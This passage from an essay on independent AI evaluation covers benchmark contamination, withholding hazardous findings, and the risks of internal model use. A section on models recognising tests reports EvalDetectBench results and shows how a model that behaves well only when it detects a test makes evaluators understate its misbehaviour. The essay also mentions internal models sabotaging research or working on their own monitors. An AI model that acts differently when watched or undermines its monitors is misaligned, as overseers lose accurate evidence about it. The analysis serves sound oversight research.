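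OpenAI recommended a different public test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. It later audited that test too and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Private questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but they can be just as faulty, as FrontierMath's were.

An evaluator could publish the method, a few sample questions and all the scores, let a second group check the private questions for mistakes, and release the full set once it retires the test. Questions the developer has not seen can help reveal inflated scores. A publication rule would therefore have to let the evaluator publish the questions after the decision rather than before it. Keeping the questions private also strengthens the case for an independent evaluator, because readers who cannot see them have to trust whoever holds them, and they have less reason to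 trust a company that sets and marks a secret test of its own product.

### Findings that could help an attacker

Evaluators may also have to withhold their results. Publishing them can be more dangerous than the public confusion Himsworth's committee feared, because a description of what a model discovered may be all an attacker needs.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

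The companies said publicly that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat, and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and people who run other systems can do the same without knowing how the attacks work. But outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that the threat is not immediate.

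The secrecy is reasonable here, since replacing cryptography across the internet takes time and attackers could use a published method immediately. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk and let other cryptographers check the results.

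A developer can have several reasons for withholding a finding, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, and only some of them concern public safety. If the developer alone decides what is too dangerous to publish, the public cannot tell whether it withheld a finding to protect people or to avoid embarrassment.

One solution is to give the complete findings to a body that can keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose full audit reports for a company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the material by subject. It would summarise the risk of misbehaving models in public, but put a company's defences against dishonest employees in a confidential annex for regulators, since the details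 could help such an employee.

Hazardous findings thus weaken the case for publishing everything before a decision, but not the case for independent testing. Who receives the findings in confidence matters more, because officials can ignore a private warning, as the Home Office ignored Porton Down's. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing whether it agrees with the evaluators' conclusion and setting a date to review what it has withheld. METR's right to say when a conclusion depends on redacted evidence is another partial safeguard.

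### Updates and use inside the company

A drug company has to show that it will sell the same product it tested, but an AI developer can change a model, its instructions, its tools or its filters while keeping the same name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions change.

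Not every small update needs a new investigation. Under their proposal, auditors would regularly review matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They would also carry out a further review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would continuously monitor for smaller changes.

Some faults appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, a problem that tests before release may not reveal. As with a drug's rare side effects, the remedy is to keep collecting evidence after release, but AI needs much more frequent reviews.

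AI models differ from drugs even more in how companies use them before release. A drug poses little danger to the public while it sits in the maker's laboratory, but AI developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Delaney and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023.

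An internal model may write the company's software, help train its successor, or work on the systems meant to monitor it. Employees may also use versions without the usual safeguards. If a model sabotages the company's research, or an employee uses it to plan an attack, the harm can begin before anyone tests the model for release. Some models may never go on sale, so customers and outside researchers would not have a chance to notice their faults.

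California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. They recommend a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

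Internal use strengthens the case for outside evaluation, because otherwise only the company's own staff can find problems. Wright wanted safety research published by the time a government authorised a weapon for use. For an AI model that could seriously damage the developer's own systems, the corresponding deadline for evaluation is the start of widespread internal use.

### Models that recognise a test

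An AI model may recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera. A chemical's effect on a volunteer's eyes doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests, using 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test.

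Their measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models whose developers keep them closed, the newest from each company did best:

| Developer | Oldest model in the study | Newest model in the study |
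|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The study may overstate how often models recognise tests in practice, because the researchers asked them directly, and a model working on a task might never consider the question. In 44 per cent of the real transcripts the model was working as an agent, mostly on code, compared with 24 per cent of the test transcripts. Many of the tests were short questions, so a model could also get some answers right by guessing that short questions were tests. But the scores would be too low if any model hid what it had recognised, which the researchers could not check.

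Some evidence suggests that models also notice tests without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent by the end.

Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Evaluators will see misbehaviour only in the tests it fails to recognise:

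0.20 × 10% = 2%

They would report a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would not correct the figure, because the error is systematic.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it believes that nobody will get hurt. After investigating the July 2026 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believes, perhaps on poor grounds, that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

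This problem strengthens the case for independent evaluators with deep access. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity have altered the part linked to recognising tests and found that the model's safety-relevant behaviour changed. Evaluators could also compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work, but the developer holds most of the records of that work. A developer that wants to release a model has little reason to look for a difference that would cast doubt on its good results.

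Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a measure of how readily models recognise each test alongside the results. Readers could then give less weight to a clean result on a test the model almost certainly recognised.
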